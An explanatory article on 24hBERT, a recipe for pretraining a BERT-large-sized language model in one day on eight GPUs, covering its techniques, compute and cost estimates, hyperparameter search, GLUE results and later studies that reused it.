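# 24hBERT: training a BERT-style language model in one day on eight GPUs

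## What BERT is and what it cost to train

24hBERT is a language model for English text that a single server with eight graphics cards can train in 24 hours. Izsak, Berchansky and Levy published the recipe in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (2021) and put the cost at $50 to $100 a run. On GLUE, a standard benchmark of sentence understanding, the model scored within 0.4 points of BERT-base, which Google trained on 16 specialised chips for four days.

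### How BERT works

Google released BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, in October 2018. A transformer is the type of neural network that nearly all language models now use. An encoder takes in a text and turns each token, which is a word or a piece of one, into a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. An extra layer on top can then use those numbers to label a sentence or pick out an answer.

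"Bidirectional" means the numbers representing each token depend on the words on both sides of it. In OpenAI's GPT, the most comparable model at the time, each token could draw only on the words to its left. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that this restriction hurts performance on tasks such as question answering, where a word's meaning often depends on words that come after it.

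Using context from both sides makes training harder to set up. A left-to-right model can learn by predicting the next word, which is not yet in its input. If the input includes the whole sentence, information about a word can pass through the layers to the position where the model is supposed to predict it, which makes the task trivial. Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding some of the words and training the model to predict them, a method they called masked language modelling (MLM).

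The BERT paper uses the example sentence "my dog is hairy". Suppose the fourth word is picked at random. The training program usually replaces it with a blank marker, so the model receives "my dog is" followed by a blank. The model outputs a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "hairy". The loss is 4.6 if that probability is 1 percent and 0.7 if it is 50 percent. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make "hairy" a little more likely in that position.

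BERT's training procedure selects 15 percent of all tokens at random. Of those, 80 percent are replaced with blanks, 10 percent are replaced with a random word ("my dog is apple") and 10 percent are left unchanged. Devlin and colleagues used this mixture because blanks don't appear after training, and they did not want a model that was good only at sentences with blanks. The original text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. But BERT predicts only about one token in seven, while a left-to-right model predicts every token, so BERT needs somewhat more training to reach the same point.

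BERT is first trained on unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining, which accounts for most of the cost. In the next stage, fine-tuning, a researcher adds one small output layer and trains the whole model briefly on labelled examples of a single task. Devlin and colleagues report that every fine-tuning result in their paper can be reproduced in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, or in a few hours on a graphics card.

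BERT came in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. The large model did better on every GLUE task, most clearly on those with little labelled data.

### What GLUE measures

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English tasks into one benchmark. Some tasks involve judging a single sentence, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a string of words is grammatical. Most involve pairs of sentences. In the largest task, MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

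The benchmark comes with a hand-built diagnostic set in the same format. In one pair, for example, the first sentence is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the second is "I have never seen a hummingbird". The right answer is "neither", because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds, but only in flight. Swapping the sentences changes the answer to "entails", because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one not flying.

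The overall GLUE score is a plain average over tasks, so RTE, with 2,500 training examples, counts as much as MNLI. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 examples per task, and the workers averaged 87.1. BERT-large had entered the public leaderboard at 80.5. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced a harder successor, *SuperGLUE*, because systems had already overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE. By 2021, a GLUE score close to BERT-base's was no longer impressive, but it was a useful check that a cheap run had reached a familiar level of quality.

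### The vocabulary of a training run

Pretraining repeats one cycle a great many times. The program takes a batch of text sequences, runs the model on them and computes the gradient, which records for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Then it makes one update. In the simplest form,

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

so the learning rate sets the size of the step. For BERT, a batch held 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, and Google ran one million updates, or roughly 40 passes over 3.3 billion words.

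BERT's learning rate rises to a peak of 0.0001 over the first 10,000 updates (the warmup), then falls linearly for the rest of the run (the decay). Warmup matters most with large batches, which call for higher learning rates. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which such rates did harm at the start of training and had to be phased in.

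Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same amount of text. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, retrained BERT under controlled conditions. They calculated that a million updates with batches of 256 sequences take as much computation as 125,000 updates with batches of about 2,000, or 31,000 with batches of about 8,000. They trained BERT-base all three ways, tuning the learning rate each time, and batch size made little difference to accuracy on MNLI, which was 84.7, 85.2 and 84.6 percent respectively.

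Gradient accumulation makes it possible to choose the batch size freely, even on a GPU with little memory. A GPU with room for 32 sequences can still train with a batch of 256 by processing eight groups of 32 one after another, adding up the gradients and making a single update at the end. This saves memory but doesn't change the amount of arithmetic.

That amount of arithmetic is the training compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. *Cramming* (Geiping and Goldstein, 2022), a later attempt at even cheaper training, estimated it by multiplying the hardware's peak speed by the length of the run. For 24hBERT, eight cards at a peak of about 125 trillion operations a second, over the 86,400 seconds in a day, give 86 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 86 exaFLOP. The same method gives 680 exaFLOP for the original BERT and 13,824 for a RoBERTa run. These figures are upper bounds,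 since no real run keeps its chips at peak speed. Izsak and colleagues also object to using FLOPs as a guide to time or money, because a count of operations ignores how well a run uses the hardware's ability to carry out many operations in parallel.

### What a run cost before 2021

Google trained BERT-base on 16 TPU chips, its own processors for neural networks, and BERT-large on 64. Each run took four days. Most university groups use graphics processors (GPUs) instead. Geiping and Goldstein cite an early estimate of 11 days for a comparable result on eight V100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre card at the time.

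Liu and colleagues concluded that Google had stopped training BERT far too early, so they used more compute and more text. They first trained a model of BERT-large's shape for 100,000 updates, which took about a day on 1,024 V100 GPUs, or some 25,000 GPU-hours. Their best model ran for 500,000 updates of the same size on ten times as much text. At the same speed, that would have taken about five days on the same GPUs.

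Meanwhile, several companies were competing to train BERT-large in the shortest time. At Google, You and colleagues cut the time to 76 minutes with LAMB, an update rule that scales the step separately for each layer, which makes very large batches workable. NVIDIA reported 47 minutes, and Microsoft (2020) reported 44. *Accelerated Large Batch Optimization of BERT Pretraining in 54 minutes* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes Amazon's entry, which ran on 192 rented cloud servers. These times don't reflect the total computing used, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

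| Run (BERT-large) | Hardware | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's baseline, from You and colleagues | 16 TPUs | 81.4 hours | about 1,300 |
| LAMB, from You and colleagues | 1,024 TPUs | 76 minutes | about 1,300 |
| NVIDIA | 1,472 V100 GPUs | 47 minutes | about 1,150 |
| Microsoft, large cluster | 1,024 V100 GPUs | 44 minutes | about 750 |
| Microsoft, single server | 16 V100 GPUs | 33 hours 13 minutes | about 530 |

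TPU-hours and GPU-hours are different units, so the first two rows can be compared only with each other. LAMB cut the training time by a factor of 64 by using 64 times as many chips, which greatly helps a company whose engineers are waiting for results but doesn't help a group with one server. Microsoft's results are more relevant to a small lab because the improvement came from better software. NVIDIA's code had needed 67 minutes on the same 1,024 GPUs. Microsoft's single-server run was also already not far from a day.

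The server was expensive, however. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (Lin, Li and Pekhimenko, 2020) gave a price range of $150,000 to $400,000 for machines of that family, or $4.8 million to $12.8 million for 32 of them. Lin and colleagues, working at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, instead trained BERT-large in 12 days on 256 low-end GPUs, in a cluster that cost about $624,000. They considered that reasonable for an academic setting. Many academics would probably disagree, since the paper also reports that the average job over a month on one of the Vector Institute's own clusters used 1.28 of its 512 GPUs.

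### Why a finished model is not always enough

Google released BERT for free, so anyone could download it and fine-tune it in an afternoon. That is enough for most applications, but not for studying pretraining itself, because a finished model's training objective, data and architecture are already fixed.

A dispute over one part of BERT's training shows the difficulty. Besides filling in blanks, the original model was trained on next-sentence prediction, which meant judging whether two passages followed one another in the source text. Devlin and colleagues reported that performance suffered without this task. Liu and colleagues doubted this and pretrained BERT-base with four arrangements of the input, two with the task and two without, for a million updates each. Dropping the task matched or slightly improved the results. They suspected that the original comparison had removed the task but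 kept the paired-passage format. Fine-tuning could not have settled the question, so it took four full pretraining runs.

Geiping and Goldstein list other work of this kind. Some researchers want to trace a model's prediction back to particular training texts, or to find out whether an attacker can corrupt a model by planting a few poisoned documents in its training data. Others study how stability and generalisation develop during training. An organisation that doubts its legal right to use a model trained on text of uncertain origin may also want to retrain it on a source it trusts. All of this requires control over the training run, usually over several runs, and at 2019 prices only a few companies could afford it. The belief that academics cannot pretrain models persisted, and in 2024 Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues set out to test it in *$100K or 100 Days*.

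### The budget behind 24hBERT

Peter Izsak and Moshe Berchansky worked at Intel Labs in Israel, and Omer Levy at Tel Aviv University. Levy had first-hand experience of the field's expensive research, having co-authored both GLUE and RoBERTa. Izsak and colleagues presented their paper in November 2021 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing.

The 24hBERT team set a budget first, then looked for the best model they could train within it. They limited each run to 24 hours on one low-end deep learning server with eight Nvidia Titan V cards, each with 12 GB of memory. RoBERTa, by comparison, was trained on 1,024 V100s with 32 GB each. The team estimated that their budget was equivalent to a day on four RTX 3090s, a newer consumer card, or 2.4 days on a single 40 GB A100, the data-centre card that succeeded the V100. The estimate of $50 to $100 is based on cloud prices at the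 time and covers one training run, but not the trial runs used to find good settings.

The researchers trained 24hBERT on BERT's original sources, English Wikipedia and the Toronto BookCorpus, which total 16 GB of text. They also narrowed the goal to classification, meaning tasks like those in GLUE where the answer is a label for a sentence or a pair of sentences. They left reading comprehension for later work. It needs longer passages, and the speed records had used it to decide when training was finished.

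## How the 24hBERT recipe fits training into one day

Izsak and colleagues built the recipe almost entirely from techniques that other groups had published separately, then searched for training settings that suited a 24-hour run. Some of the techniques reduce the computation needed for each sequence of text, and others make fuller use of the same graphics cards. The model also trains on much less text than BERT did.

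### Less work for each sequence

24hBERT trains only on sequences of up to 128 tokens, while BERT's maximum was 512. Shorter sequences reduce the computation needed for attention, the step that relates each token to all the others, because that computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Four 128-token sequences have about 66,000 pairs of tokens to compare, while one 512-token sequence with the same amount of text has about 262,000.

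Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on sequences of 128 tokens for the first 90 percent of its updates, then switched to 512 tokens so that the model could learn the later positions. 24hBERT leaves out that last stage. GLUE's sentences are short, so long sequences would have helped little. Short sequences also need less padding (filler that brings a text up to full length) and leave memory free for a larger model. However, the model never learns positions beyond 128.

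The team also dropped next-sentence prediction, following Liu and colleagues, and trained on single stretches of text instead of pairs of passages. They did this to improve model quality rather than to save computation, since the task itself needed little.

Izsak and colleagues kept masked language modelling, although a more efficient objective was available. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) used a small network to replace some words with plausible alternatives and trained the main model to judge whether each token was original, so it learned from all tokens instead of 15 percent of them. With the size and training compute of BERT-base, it scored 85.1 on GLUE's development data, compared with 82.2 for their version of BERT. Izsak and colleagues preferred a model that can fill in blanks, because users can then pose a task as a sentence to complete. When they gave 24hBERT only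 a few labelled film reviews, it classified reviews much better with such prompts than without them.

### A large model that tolerates large steps

The recipe uses BERT-large, which has three times the parameters of BERT-base, despite the small budget because earlier studies had found that larger models reach a lower loss in the same wall-clock time. Larger models process fewer sequences per hour but learn more from each one.

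It is unclear how much this helped 24hBERT, because the team did not report a BERT-base model trained with their own tuned settings. Geiping and Goldstein later trained transformers of many sizes and shapes on a single GPU for 24 hours, and nearly all finished with a loss of around 1.9. The larger models learned more per token, but the smaller ones processed enough extra text to catch up. These runs used about one-fifteenth of 24hBERT's compute, so the result could differ on eight GPUs.

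24hBERT also applies layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard range, before each block of computation, whereas BERT applies it afterwards. This keeps training stable at high learning rates and with a short warmup, though it saves no time directly. In Geiping and Goldstein's experiments, restoring BERT's original architecture while keeping their aggressive training settings cut the average GLUE score from 78.6 to 27.7. A few changes to that architecture, including the earlier normalisation, raised the score to 76.7.

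### Faster code

The software is built on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's open-source training library. Each of the eight cards holds a full copy of the model and works on different sequences, and the cards then combine their gradients. DeepSpeed also supports mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The 16-bit numbers take half the memory, and the Titan V has special circuits that process them much faster. DeepSpeed's *BERT Pre-training* guide provides a command for training BERT-large this way on 128-token sequences, so a small lab doesn't have to write this code itself.

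Izsak and colleagues added three lower-level changes and measured the time they saved:

- **Predicting only at masked positions.** Only about 19 positions in a 128-token sequence count towards the loss, so the code does not compute vocabulary scores at the other 109. This saved 3.91 percent of training time.
- **Fused linear layers.** A GPU normally runs each operation separately, reading its input from memory and writing the result back. Fusing a matrix multiplication with the two small steps that follow it avoids some of that traffic. This brought the total saving to 4.39 percent.
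- **Fused layer normalisation.** A faster version from NVIDIA's APEX library brought the total to 7.28 percent, or 1.75 hours out of 24.

The team also avoided leaving the GPUs idle while data loaded. They masked the text before training, making ten copies of the corpus with different words hidden in each, then shuffled everything and loaded it into the server's main memory. Liu and colleagues had recommended choosing new masks during training, but Izsak and colleagues judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation. A one-day run covers about 12 billion tokens, or three to four passes over the corpus, so ten copies are enough to avoid repeating masks.

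### From 26 days to one

To measure the combined effect, the team compared their code with Google's on the same server. The table shows how long BERT-large would take to process 256 million sequences, the number used in BERT's original training of one million updates. The last column gives the time per update.

| Code | Batch size | Updates | Days | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | 128 | 2,000,000 | 26.33 | 1.1 |
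| 24hBERT's | 128 | 2,000,000 | 14.11 | 0.6 |
| 24hBERT's | 256 | 1,000,000 | 8.34 | 0.7 |
| 24hBERT's | 4,096 | 63,000 | 2.74 | 3.8 |
| 24hBERT's | 8,192 | 31,000 | 2.53 | 7.0 |
| 24hBERT's | 16,384 | 16,000 | 2.41 | 13.3 |

At the same batch size of 128, the new code nearly halves the training time, from 26.33 days to 14.11. The three lower-level changes account for only a small part of this reduction. Most of it probably comes from mixed precision and DeepSpeed, which the team did not measure separately.

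The next two reductions, to 8.34 days and then to 2.74, come from making fewer, larger updates. The amount of text is the same, but an update on 256 sequences takes hardly longer than one on 128. A simple formula fits all five timings of the new code closely:

seconds per update ≈ 0.5 + 0.2 × (batch size ÷ 256)

The second term is the time spent processing the text, about 2.3 days for 256 million sequences whatever the batch size. The half-second is a fixed overhead on every update. A likely cause is that the cards have to exchange gradients for 340 million parameters, or about 680 megabytes in 16-bit form, before the program can adjust the model. This overhead adds up to 5.8 days over a million updates, but less than nine hours over 63,000.

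Gradient accumulation lets the larger batch fit in 12 GB of memory. In the published code, Intel Labs' *academic-budget-bert* (2021), each card processes 32 sequences at a time, so eight cards process 256 per round. The program makes one update every 16 rounds, for a batch of 4,096. A larger batch would save little more time, because the fixed overhead of updates is already small.

The last reduction, from 2.74 days to one, comes from training on less text. In 24 hours the server completes about 23,000 updates of 4,096 sequences each. That is about 94 million sequences, or 37 percent of the 256 million in the table.

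### How much arithmetic the run needed

A common rule, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide explains, puts the training compute of a transformer at 6 × parameters × tokens. Running the model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. This gives the following estimates:

- 24hBERT: 6 × 340 million × 12.1 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs
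- BERT-base: 6 × 110 million × 42.6 billion ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

By this estimate, the two runs needed nearly the same amount of arithmetic, and 24hBERT was cheaper mainly because it used its hardware more efficiently. Geiping and Goldstein estimate that 24hBERT's hardware could perform at most 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run achieved a little under 30 percent of the peak. The same calculation gives about 4 percent for Google's BERT-base run. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs.

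The estimate assumes full sequences and ignores the computation needed to compare tokens in attention. The largest uncertainty is how much text BERT-base processed during training. The 42.6 billion token figure assumes batches of 256 sequences throughout, with 128 tokens per sequence for 90 percent of the updates and 512 for the rest. But Devlin and colleagues also describe 128,000 tokens per batch and about 40 passes over the corpus, which implies roughly 130 billion tokens and triples the compute. Clark and colleagues published a count of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for BERT-base, also well above the lower estimate. If the higher figures are right, 24hBERT also saved a good deal of arithmetic.

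A comparison on the team's own server avoids part of this problem. Google's code would have needed 5.85 days there to train BERT-base on 256 million sequences. If those sequences were 128 tokens long, as 24hBERT's were, that training would have required slightly less arithmetic than 24hBERT completed in one day.

### The search for good settings

BERT's original settings were meant for a much longer run, so the team tested new ones. They tried three batch sizes (4,096, 8,192 and 16,384), three peak learning rates (0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002) and four warmup lengths (0, 2, 4 and 6 percent of the schedule). They also varied whether the learning rate would take one, three or nine days to fall to zero, which made 108 combinations in all.

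The researchers stopped any run whose loss was still above 6 after three hours, which removed runs that were failing to learn, such as those without warmup. After 12 hours they kept the better-performing half and trained those to the full 24 hours.

Even so, the search cost far more than the final run. If all 108 combinations had reached 12 hours and 54 had continued, the total would have been

108 × 12 + 54 × 12 = 1,944 hours, or 81 days on the server.

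At $50 to $100 a day, that is about $4,000 to $8,000. This is an upper bound. If the three-hour rule removed exactly the 27 combinations without warmup, the total was about 64 days. Either way, a group with one such server would have needed at least two months to find the recipe. Others can reuse the settings without paying for the search, but a group developing a new recipe should budget for its own search.

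The winning run used a batch of 4,096, a peak learning rate of 0.002 and 6 percent warmup, with the learning rate reaching zero at 24 hours. The program sets the rate by the clock instead of counting updates. With *t* as the number of hours since the start:

- during the first 1.44 hours, learning rate = 0.002 × *t* ÷ 1.44
- after that, learning rate = 0.002 × (24 − *t*) ÷ 22.56

The exact peak learning rate mattered little. The five best combinations all used the one-day schedule, and their losses ranged from 1.717 to 1.723. The example command from Intel Labs is labelled as the paper's best configuration, but it sets the peak at 0.001, which gave a loss of 1.720 in the search, slightly above the lowest.

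A batch size of 16,384 would let the server process about 14 percent more text in a day than a batch size of 4,096, but with only about a quarter as many updates to the model. The 4,096 batch did best, and since it was the smallest tested, an even smaller one might have done better.

### Why the learning rate should reach zero on time

After 24 hours of training with BERT's default settings, the team's BERT-base model had a loss of 2.050 and its BERT-large model had a loss of 2.318. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 13 and 10 percent for the correct word, compared with about 18 percent at a loss of 1.717.

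This shows that the defaults suit a one-day run badly, but it's not a fair test of the recipe's other parts. The BERT-base run was one day into a three-day schedule, so its learning rate was still about three quarters of its peak. The BERT-large run was one day into an 8.3-day schedule, and the listed warmup of 11.1 percent would have taken the first 22 hours. The 11.1 percent is also puzzling, because Devlin and colleagues used 10,000 warmup updates out of a million, or 1 percent.

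Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) explain in *No Train No Gain* why such comparisons mislead. A model usually reaches its best performance only once the learning rate has finished falling. Suppose a new method completes its training schedule in 20 hours and the ordinary method needs 24. At hour 20, the ordinary method's learning rate is still falling, so the new method will look better even if an ordinary run planned for 20 hours would have matched it.

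Kaddour and colleagues therefore gave every method the same time budget and a schedule fitted to it. They tested six techniques meant to speed up training. Two skip part of the network for some of the run, two select the most useful training examples, and two replace AdamW, the standard update rule that 24hBERT also uses. After 24 hours, none clearly beat ordinary training on GLUE or the harder SuperGLUE. Layer stacking, which trains a shallow network first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, came closest. It averaged 79.4 on GLUE against 78.3 for ordinary training, but the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

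These results show that ordinary training with a well-planned schedule is hard to improve on, but they don't isolate the effect of the schedule, since every method had one. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues tested that effect directly in *Straight to Zero* (2025) by training hundreds of left-to-right models with different schedules and peak learning rates. Lowering the learning rate linearly to zero consistently worked better than the more common practice of stopping at 10 percent of the peak, provided the model was trained on at least about 20 tokens per parameter. In one case, a model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with the rate lowered to zero had a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 with the rate lowered to 10 percent.

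According to Bergsma and colleagues, large steps early in training move the model away from its random starting point. Later, the main obstacle is noise, because each batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction, and smaller steps average that noise over more batches. 24hBERT saw about 35 tokens per parameter, which is within the range where lowering the learning rate to zero helped. The advantage may be smaller for 24hBERT, though, because they expected it to shrink with large batches, which give less noisy estimates.

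### Other GPUs, and whether accumulation is wasteful

Izsak and colleagues also timed the recipe on newer cards:

| Hardware | Days | Sequences per card at a time | Rounds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Titan V (12 GB) | 1.00 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 5.84 | 112 | 37 |
| 4 RTX 3090 | 1.55 | 112 | 9 |
| 1 A100 (40 GB) | 2.75 | 200 | 20 |
| 4 A100 | 0.74 | 200 | 5 |

The team estimated rough equivalent times for the RTX 3090 and the A100, which were shorter, by multiplying memory by hours. That product is a poor measure of speed.

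Every setup in the table relies on gradient accumulation, which Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) call wasteful in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*. They trained left-to-right models with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. With suitable settings, small batches did as well as large ones or better for the same amount of arithmetic, and they were less sensitive to the learning rate. Accumulation then gives up useful updates for no benefit, so they recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy.

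But they make an exception for training on several devices that each hold a copy of the model, where exchanging gradients can be the bottleneck. 24hBERT's eight-card server works this way. Based on the timings, without accumulation the batch would be 256 and the server would process about 31 million sequences in a day instead of 94 million. To compensate, the model would have to learn much more from each sequence.

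The exception doesn't cover the single-card setups, which have no other copies to exchange gradients with. Someone training 24hBERT on one RTX 3090 could try updating after every 112 sequences instead of waiting for 37 rounds. AdamW scales each parameter's step using a running average of its recent squared gradients, and 24hBERT keeps 98 percent of the old average at each update. According to Marek and colleagues, that average would cover too little text with smaller batches. Their rule is to raise 0.98 to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one, here 112 ÷ 4,096, which gives about 0.9994. The learning rate would probably need to come down too.

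## How well the recipe worked, for its authors and for others

24hBERT averaged 81.1 on GLUE's test sets, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base and 83.0 for BERT-large. Izsak and colleagues report that it beat BERT-base by 57.1 to 55.1 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. A CoLA score of 0 is no better than guessing. 24hBERT's overall average was still 0.4 points lower than BERT-base's, so it must have trailed by about 0.7 points on average across the other tasks.

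GLUE's organisers keep the test answers private and score the predictions that researchers upload. Each task also has a development set with public answers, which researchers use to choose settings. Scores on the two sets can differ a lot, so a test score can only be compared with another test score. For example, a model that Princeton researchers trained with the 24hBERT recipe scored 70.8 on the test set of QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions, and 87.8 on its development set.

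### A larger model with generous fine-tuning

24hBERT is as big as BERT-large but scores 1.9 points lower, roughly matching BERT-base, which is a third of its size. It also needs about three times as much computation as BERT-base to process the same text. After about 50 billion tokens, the extra computation would equal that of the whole training run. Few research groups will process that much text, but a company that analyses web pages might.

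Two fine-tuning practices also raised the scores. For three tasks that compare pairs of sentences (RTE, MRPC and STS-B), the team fine-tuned the model on MNLI first and then on the task itself. RTE probably gains most from this, because it involves the same kind of judgement as MNLI but has far fewer training examples. The team also searched for the best fine-tuning settings for each task separately. Both practices were common, but 81.1 isn't comparable with averages obtained without them. They probably didn't favour 24hBERT over BERT-base, though. The team's figure of 81.5 for BERT-base is well above the 79.6 that Devlin and colleagues originally published, which suggests that the team fine-tuned BERT-base in a similar way.

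Izsak and colleagues also ran a smaller test of whether the recipe works outside English. They pretrained a model on French Wikipedia without retuning any settings and fine-tuned it on the French part of XNLI, a multilingual counterpart of MNLI. It got 78.5 percent right, against 79.1 percent for CamemBERT, an established French model. This is good evidence that the settings aren't specific to the English data, though the test covers only one task in one closely related language.

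The evidence for keeping masked language modelling instead of ELECTRA's objective is weaker. The team's film-review test compares the same model with and without prompts, so it doesn't show how an ELECTRA model trained on the same budget would have scored on GLUE.

### A Princeton study of how many words to hide

The recipe's main purpose was to let academics run their own pretraining experiments, and a group at Princeton soon did. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) questioned the 15% masking rate that nearly every successor to BERT had copied. They wrote that the 24hBERT recipe let them run "a large amount of experiments in an academic setup". They used eight GTX 2080 cards, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and sequence length as Izsak and colleagues, and trained each standard model for 23,000 updates.

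They made two changes. They used RoBERTa's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because it did better in early tests. They also replaced every selected token with a blank instead of using BERT's mixture. Their model with the usual 15 percent masking is therefore a close but not exact replication of 24hBERT.

The table compares its test scores with those Devlin and colleagues published for BERT-base. The averages count MNLI's two test sets separately, as Devlin and colleagues did.

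| Task | BERT-base, as first published | Princeton, 15% masked | Princeton, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (two test sets) | 84.6 / 83.4 | 84.2 / 83.4 | 84.7 / 84.0 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| QQP | 71.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| CoLA | 52.1 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| RTE (extra MNLI training at Princeton) | 66.4 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| MRPC (extra MNLI training at Princeton) | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
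| STS-B (extra MNLI training at Princeton) | 85.8 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Average | 79.6 | 80.4 | 80.8 |

On the tasks without extra MNLI training, the 15 percent model is always within 0.7 points of BERT-base and on average about 0.2 points behind. So the near-parity that Izsak and colleagues reported doesn't depend on the extra training. The Princeton average is about 0.7 points below their 81.1, mostly because the replication scored 51.8 on CoLA instead of 57.1. 24hBERT's two-point win on CoLA therefore looks unreliable. CoLA scores are erratic in general; the 40 percent model beats the 15 percent model on the development set but trails it on the test set.

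Hiding 40 percent of the tokens instead of 15 percent improved scores on most tasks, though usually by less than a point. On the development sets of QNLI and QQP, the 40 percent model matched the final score of the 15 percent model in about half the training time. The best rate was about 40 percent for the large model, 20 percent for one the size of BERT-base and 15 percent for a smaller one with 51 million parameters.

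Wettig and colleagues explain this as the balance of two opposing effects. Hiding more tokens gives the model more predictions to learn from in each sequence, but it also leaves less context for making them. They separated the effects by varying one while holding the other fixed:

- With 40 percent of tokens hidden, predicting only half of them lowered MNLI development accuracy from 84.5 to 83.7.
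- With predictions for 40 percent of tokens but only 20 percent hidden at a time, accuracy rose to 85.7. With only 5 percent hidden at a time, it reached 86.9.

The second arrangement is an improvement, but it makes training take far longer because the program has to process several copies of each sequence with different tokens hidden, eight in the 5 percent case. It does show why a higher masking rate can help, since extra predictions take almost no additional computation when they come from the same pass.

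To address 24hBERT's short-sequence limit, the group trained their models for another 2,300 updates on 512-token sequences. They then fine-tuned the models on SQuAD, a benchmark in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The 15 percent model scored 88.0 on F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, and the 40 percent model scored 89.8. Devlin and colleagues had reported 88.5 for BERT-base. The limit is thus fairly easy to remove, although the 10 percent increase in updates understates the extra training. If the batch stayed at 4,096 sequences, each of these updates covered four times as much text as before.

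The masking result calls for caution because the group fine-tuned each model several times but could not afford to repeat the pretraining with different random starting points. A difference of a few tenths of a point could therefore be due to chance. Each pretraining run takes a day on eight GPUs, which becomes expensive when every condition in a study needs three or four runs.

The other reason is that the benefit of masking 40 percent of tokens instead of 15 percent shrank with more training. When the group extended the runs to 125,000 updates, the 15 percent model led on the matched MNLI development set, 87.5 to 86.6, while the 40 percent model led on SST-2, 94.7 to 94.1. A finding from a short run may only apply to short runs, which matters for anyone using a short recipe as a stand-in for longer training.

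### Cheap runs to choose a design, expensive ones to check it

Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Mask More and Mask Later*, used the recipe to develop a faster training method. In ordinary masked language modelling, the blanks that replace hidden tokens pass through every layer of the network, even though they carry no information except their position. Liao and colleagues kept the blanks out of the main network and added them back only for two small layers at the end, which they discarded after pretraining. Hiding more tokens therefore shortened the sequence in the main network and reduced the arithmetic it needed.

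They re-implemented 24hBERT as their main baseline, also with RoBERTa's tokenizer. A run took nine hours on 16 V100s, or 144 GPU-hours, which was little enough computation for them to compare several depths and widths for the extra layers, as well as different masking rates. On GLUE's development sets, their 24hBERT averaged 84.3 with 15 percent masking and 85.0 with 40 percent, which supports the Princeton finding. Their own method also reached 85.0, with half the tokens masked and 68 percent of the computation.

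Liao and colleagues then tried the method on a base-size model with RoBERTa's longer recipe, which took about 36 hours on 32 V100s, or eight times as many GPU-hours. It averaged 85.0, against 84.9 for their retrained RoBERTa, with 78 percent of the computation, a smaller saving than in the short runs. This seems a sensible way to use a recipe like 24hBERT: make the many design choices on short runs, then do a few longer ones to see whether the result holds.

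Their comparison also lists a base-size ELECTRA, which scored 85.1, only slightly higher than the retrained RoBERTa, with about 13 percent less computation. ELECTRA's advantage over a well-trained masked language model was therefore modest, and Izsak and colleagues may not have lost much by keeping the older masked-language-modeling objective. However, none of these ELECTRA or RoBERTa runs was limited to 24hBERT's budget.

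### One GPU instead of eight

Geiping and Goldstein's *Cramming* tested a much smaller budget of one GPU for 24 hours and ruled out any use of existing pretrained models. Its fine-tuning rules were also stricter than those of Izsak and colleagues. Every GLUE task had to use the same settings, with at most five passes over its own training data and no extra training on MNLI.

They trained models with the 24hBERT recipe and with their own on three cards, the RTX 2080 Ti from 2018 and the newer RTX A4000 and RTX A6000. At peak speed, these cards could perform 5, 8 and 13 exaFLOP a day, while 24hBERT's server could perform 86. The table shows average GLUE development scores from the first version of the paper in 2022 and the version presented at the ICML conference in July 2023.

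| GPU | 24hBERT recipe, 2022 | 24hBERT recipe, 2023 | Own recipe, 2022 | Own recipe, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 69.7 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RTX A4000 | 49.9 | 58.3 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| RTX A6000 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 78.6 | 80.4 |

Google's fully trained BERT-base scored about 81 under the same fine-tuning rules in both versions.

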